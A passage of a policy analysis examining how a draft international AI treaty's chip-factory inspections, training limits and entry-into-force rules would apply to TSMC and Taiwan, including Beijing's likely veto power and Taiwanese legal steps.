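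The restrictions in Article VI apply to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State", so they would cover TSMC whether or not Taiwan is a state. Saying that Taiwan is not a state, as the United States and Japan did under the ozone treaty, would not exempt the company.

As the text stands, the agreement would cover TSMC only if Taiwan is part of the PRC, as Beijing claims. The factories there would then be on a party's territory, and the PRC would be responsible for declaring them. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, but Beijing's diplomats would probably notice it, since they made the same argument about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1992.

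Drafters could fix the problem by defining "party" to include any government that controls AI chip factories and has accepted the agreement's duties in writing. The Pacific tuna convention does something close to this for "fishing entities". They could instead exempt non-parties that follow the rules, as the ozone treaty does. An exemption would keep TSMC's factories open, but Taiwan would have fewer rights than a party. Under the draft, only a party can refuse individual inspectors during a challenge inspection, dispute another party's conduct or send a representative to the division that controls research.

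### Beijing's power over TSMC

Beijing would need Washington's agreement to order a challenge inspection in Taiwan, but it could block AI chip production there on its own. TSMC could make AI chips only after the CTB had declared the monitoring acceptable, and Beijing could veto that declaration. Beijing would have some reason for restraint, since Washington could do the same to factories in the PRC. But Beijing's threat would be greater, because TSMC makes far more of the world's AI chips than those factories do.

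Article X also requires the CTB to give both governments everything it learns. If inspectors recorded how many chips TSMC made for Nvidia in March, Beijing would receive the figure. Under the article, inspectors on challenge inspections must protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant, but the CTB could not withhold anything they passed on.

The training rules would bring PRC officials to Taiwan, because every run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and PRC inspectors on site. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in about a week, so a Taiwanese university with a small cluster could need a PRC inspector on campus.

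The draft's research controls could do the same at TSMC's laboratories. Article VIII restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", the work that keeps TSMC ahead of its competitors. One suggested way to enforce the research rules is to place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Beijing less control. Every party has a vote in a general conference, and a 15-member council approves challenge inspections by majority. Beijing would have one of the council's five permanent seats but no veto over inspections. The agency's own staff would do the monitoring and would normally not share information about declared training runs. This suits Taiwan better, but the draft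 has the same ban on non-parties running chip factories. Beijing would also probably fight harder to keep Taiwan out, because a seat in a body where each party has a vote would look more like statehood.

### An example: counting chips at a TSMC factory

Suppose an AI agreement's only rule for Taiwan were that inspectors count the AI chips leaving each TSMC factory. Nobody has proposed this exact rule, and the steps in this example come from combining the draft treaty with Taiwanese law.

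Counting the chips is hard because a factory produces wafers, discs of silicon that each hold dozens of dies, and some of the dies do not work. A plant that finished 1,000 wafers a week with 60 AI dies on each would make 60,000 dies a week. If 45,000 passed their tests, inspectors would have to account for every one of them and see the 15,000 rejects destroyed, since Article V treats a broken chip as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction.

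If inspectors lost track of 0.1% of one week's working dies, 45 would go missing. By the draft's estimates, 45 chips as powerful as the H100 would take about 260 days to reach the banned amount of training, so a single week's error would do little harm. But if inspectors made the same error every week for a year, they would lose track of 2,340 chips, which could reach that amount in five days.

Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the plant. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving each other's factories, but an X-ray of a lorry would not show what its chips can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring factories to locate new chips, then tracking them with cameras or devices on the chips. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower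 programmes, which can reveal false claims about production. A count at the factory would not by itself have caught the TSMC dies that reached Huawei, because they apparently left as another company's order, so someone would also have to follow each chip to the data centre.

Before any of this could happen, Taiwan would have to go through five steps:

| Step | Who acts | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
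| Declaration | President and cabinet | President or premier |
| Three-way agreement | CTB, AIT and TECRO | Beijing, Washington or Taipei |
| Domestic law | Cabinet drafts a bill | Cabinet |
| Vote | Legislative Yuan | Any majority of members present |
| First inspection | CTB inspectors and TSMC | TSMC, the cabinet, or either Council member |

Taiwan's president could easily declare that the government accepts the rule, list the factories it covers and invite inspectors, probably without a vote. Beijing could not prevent the declaration, but it could veto any formal reply from the CTB. Even after the declaration, TSMC would have no legal duty to admit inspectors.

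The three-way agreement would settle what inspectors may see, where disputes go, and who takes over if the CTB withdraws. Beijing might refuse to approve it, or might demand that Taipei first accept the one-China principle. Washington and Taipei could then sign an agreement without the CTB. American inspectors would count the chips and give the totals to the Council.

Beijing might accept American totals if it could check them against other countries' records. Governments would have to register the chips in their larger data centres and update the list every 90 days. If American inspectors reported that 500,000 chips had left Taiwan and only 450,000 appeared in the registers, Beijing would know that 50,000 were in transit, in small groups exempt from registration, or missing. It could ask where they were without sending anyone to Taiwan. It would need only totals by chip type and destination,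 so drafters could amend Article X to keep more detailed records with the inspectors.

Taiwan would also need a statute that requires TSMC to admit inspectors, keep records of its wafers and destroy rejected dies. The statute would have to specify what TSMC's staff may tell inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer who explained a protected chipmaking process to an inspector might fear prosecution under the National Security Act if the details reached Beijing.

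The Legislative Yuan would vote on both the agreement and the statute by ordinary majority, so the cabinet would need support from the KMT or the TPP. The cabinet would be more likely to get it if the inspectors were not PRC officials, because opponents could otherwise argue that this was a political agreement with Beijing, which would need a three-quarters vote and a referendum.

Even after a yes vote, TSMC might restrict access during the first inspection to protect its customers' designs, or the cabinet might refuse an inspector's visa. The CTB would then have to declare the monitoring acceptable, and either Council member could veto its decision. By then Taiwan would have passed a law and opened its factories, so Beijing could use the veto to demand further concessions. The three-way agreement should therefore remove the veto for factories that meet published standards.

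### Three ways to write the entry-into-force clause

The draft refers several times to its entry into force, but no article explains when that happens or how a government joins. The version accompanying the book has the same gap. Drafters who wanted to be sure of Taiwan's factories could choose among three clauses:

| Clause | Condition | Who could hold up the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name Taiwan | Taiwan ratifies as a required party | Beijing, the depositary or Taiwan's legislature |
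| Count a special category of member | Participants with 90% of AI chip production accept the rules | Taiwan's legislature, or a depositary that refuses its papers |
| Certify inspections | An agency confirms that inspectors are working at every listed factory | Taiwan's legislature, TSMC or a government with a veto over the agency |

Naming Taiwan would give it the most recognition, so Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign. Lists of required parties are also risky. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty names 44 states that must ratify, and it has never entered into force because several have not. A similar clause here would let a majority in Taipei block limits on AI for the whole world.

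A production threshold could have the same effect without mentioning Taiwan. With Huawei's share at about 6%, no group of participants could reach 90% of production without Taiwan's factories. The Montreal Protocol used a similar test, based on members' share of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The agreement would have to accept documents from participants that are not states and send them to a depositary willing to receive them. It would also have to credit each chip to the government that controls the factory, or Washington could claim Taiwan's output because American companies designed the chips. Meeting the threshold would show that Taiwan had accepted the rules, but not that inspectors had arrived.

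Certification tests that directly. An annex could list factories by address, and the limits on AI would begin once inspectors had access to all of them, so no one would have to decide Taiwan's status. This is probably the best of the three options, but it needs careful drafting. The CTB would have to exist before it could certify anything, so the agreement would have to set up the agency first and impose the limits later. The rule that stops unmonitored production would also have to wait for the second stage, or TSMC might have to close before its first inspection. Neither Council member should be able to veto the certificate. If inspections had not begun after, say, 18 months, the parties could meet to decide whether to go ahead without them, which would reduce the reward for stalling.

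### Likely objections

The three governments' documented positions come from other disputes, so how they would react to this draft is a matter of inference.

In the Pacific tuna talks, Beijing insisted that Taiwan could not be a contracting party. It would therefore probably object to a definition that made Taiwan a party, and to an agreement that Washington signed on Taiwan's behalf. It might propose to declare TSMC's factories itself. But the agreement would give Beijing two things it lacks now: limits on American AI and information about how many chips American companies buy. Those gains might persuade it to accept wording like the wording it accepted for fishing.

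Taipei ruled out PRC inspectors at its chemical plants in 2007, and it would probably object to the draft's training inspectors and data sharing on the same grounds. The DPP, which regards Taiwan as already sovereign, could not let Beijing declare TSMC's factories. The KMT might be more flexible about names, but it too would have to justify having PRC officials in Taiwanese laboratories.

Taipei would have more reason to fear Article XII. It lets a party use force, as a last resort, against facilities that support the development of superintelligence, and other parties agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The article bans permanent occupation and annexation and requires credible evidence. But the Council reviews each attack and can act only by consensus, so Beijing could block a finding against itself. Taiwanese leaders would worry that the PRC could accuse TSMC of hiding chips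 and cite the treaty to justify a strike. Drafters could reduce that risk by exempting any factory under inspection.

The economic terms would also be hard to accept. A cap on production would limit Taiwan's most valuable industry. It could also weaken the "silicon shield", the expectation that other countries will defend Taiwan because they need its chips. The Stimson Center thinks closer work with American AI companies could strengthen that shield. If Taiwan counted as a party and later wanted to leave, Article XV would require it to remove or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre processes or better, so the requirement would affect far more than AI chip production.

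A three-way agreement would fit Washington's existing policy on Taiwan, so American objections would mostly concern the PRC. The draft would normally allow sales between parties. TSMC could again supply Chinese companies that American export controls now cut off, as long as the chips went into monitored data centres. Washington would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and might expose sensitive information.

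The United States would also have to guarantee the arrangement in Taiwan, as it does for nuclear inspections. Its leverage in the nuclear case came partly from wanting Taiwan to go without a bomb, whereas here it would be asking Taiwan to limit a product that American companies are eager to buy. Taipei would want to know whether the next president would still enforce the limits on those companies.
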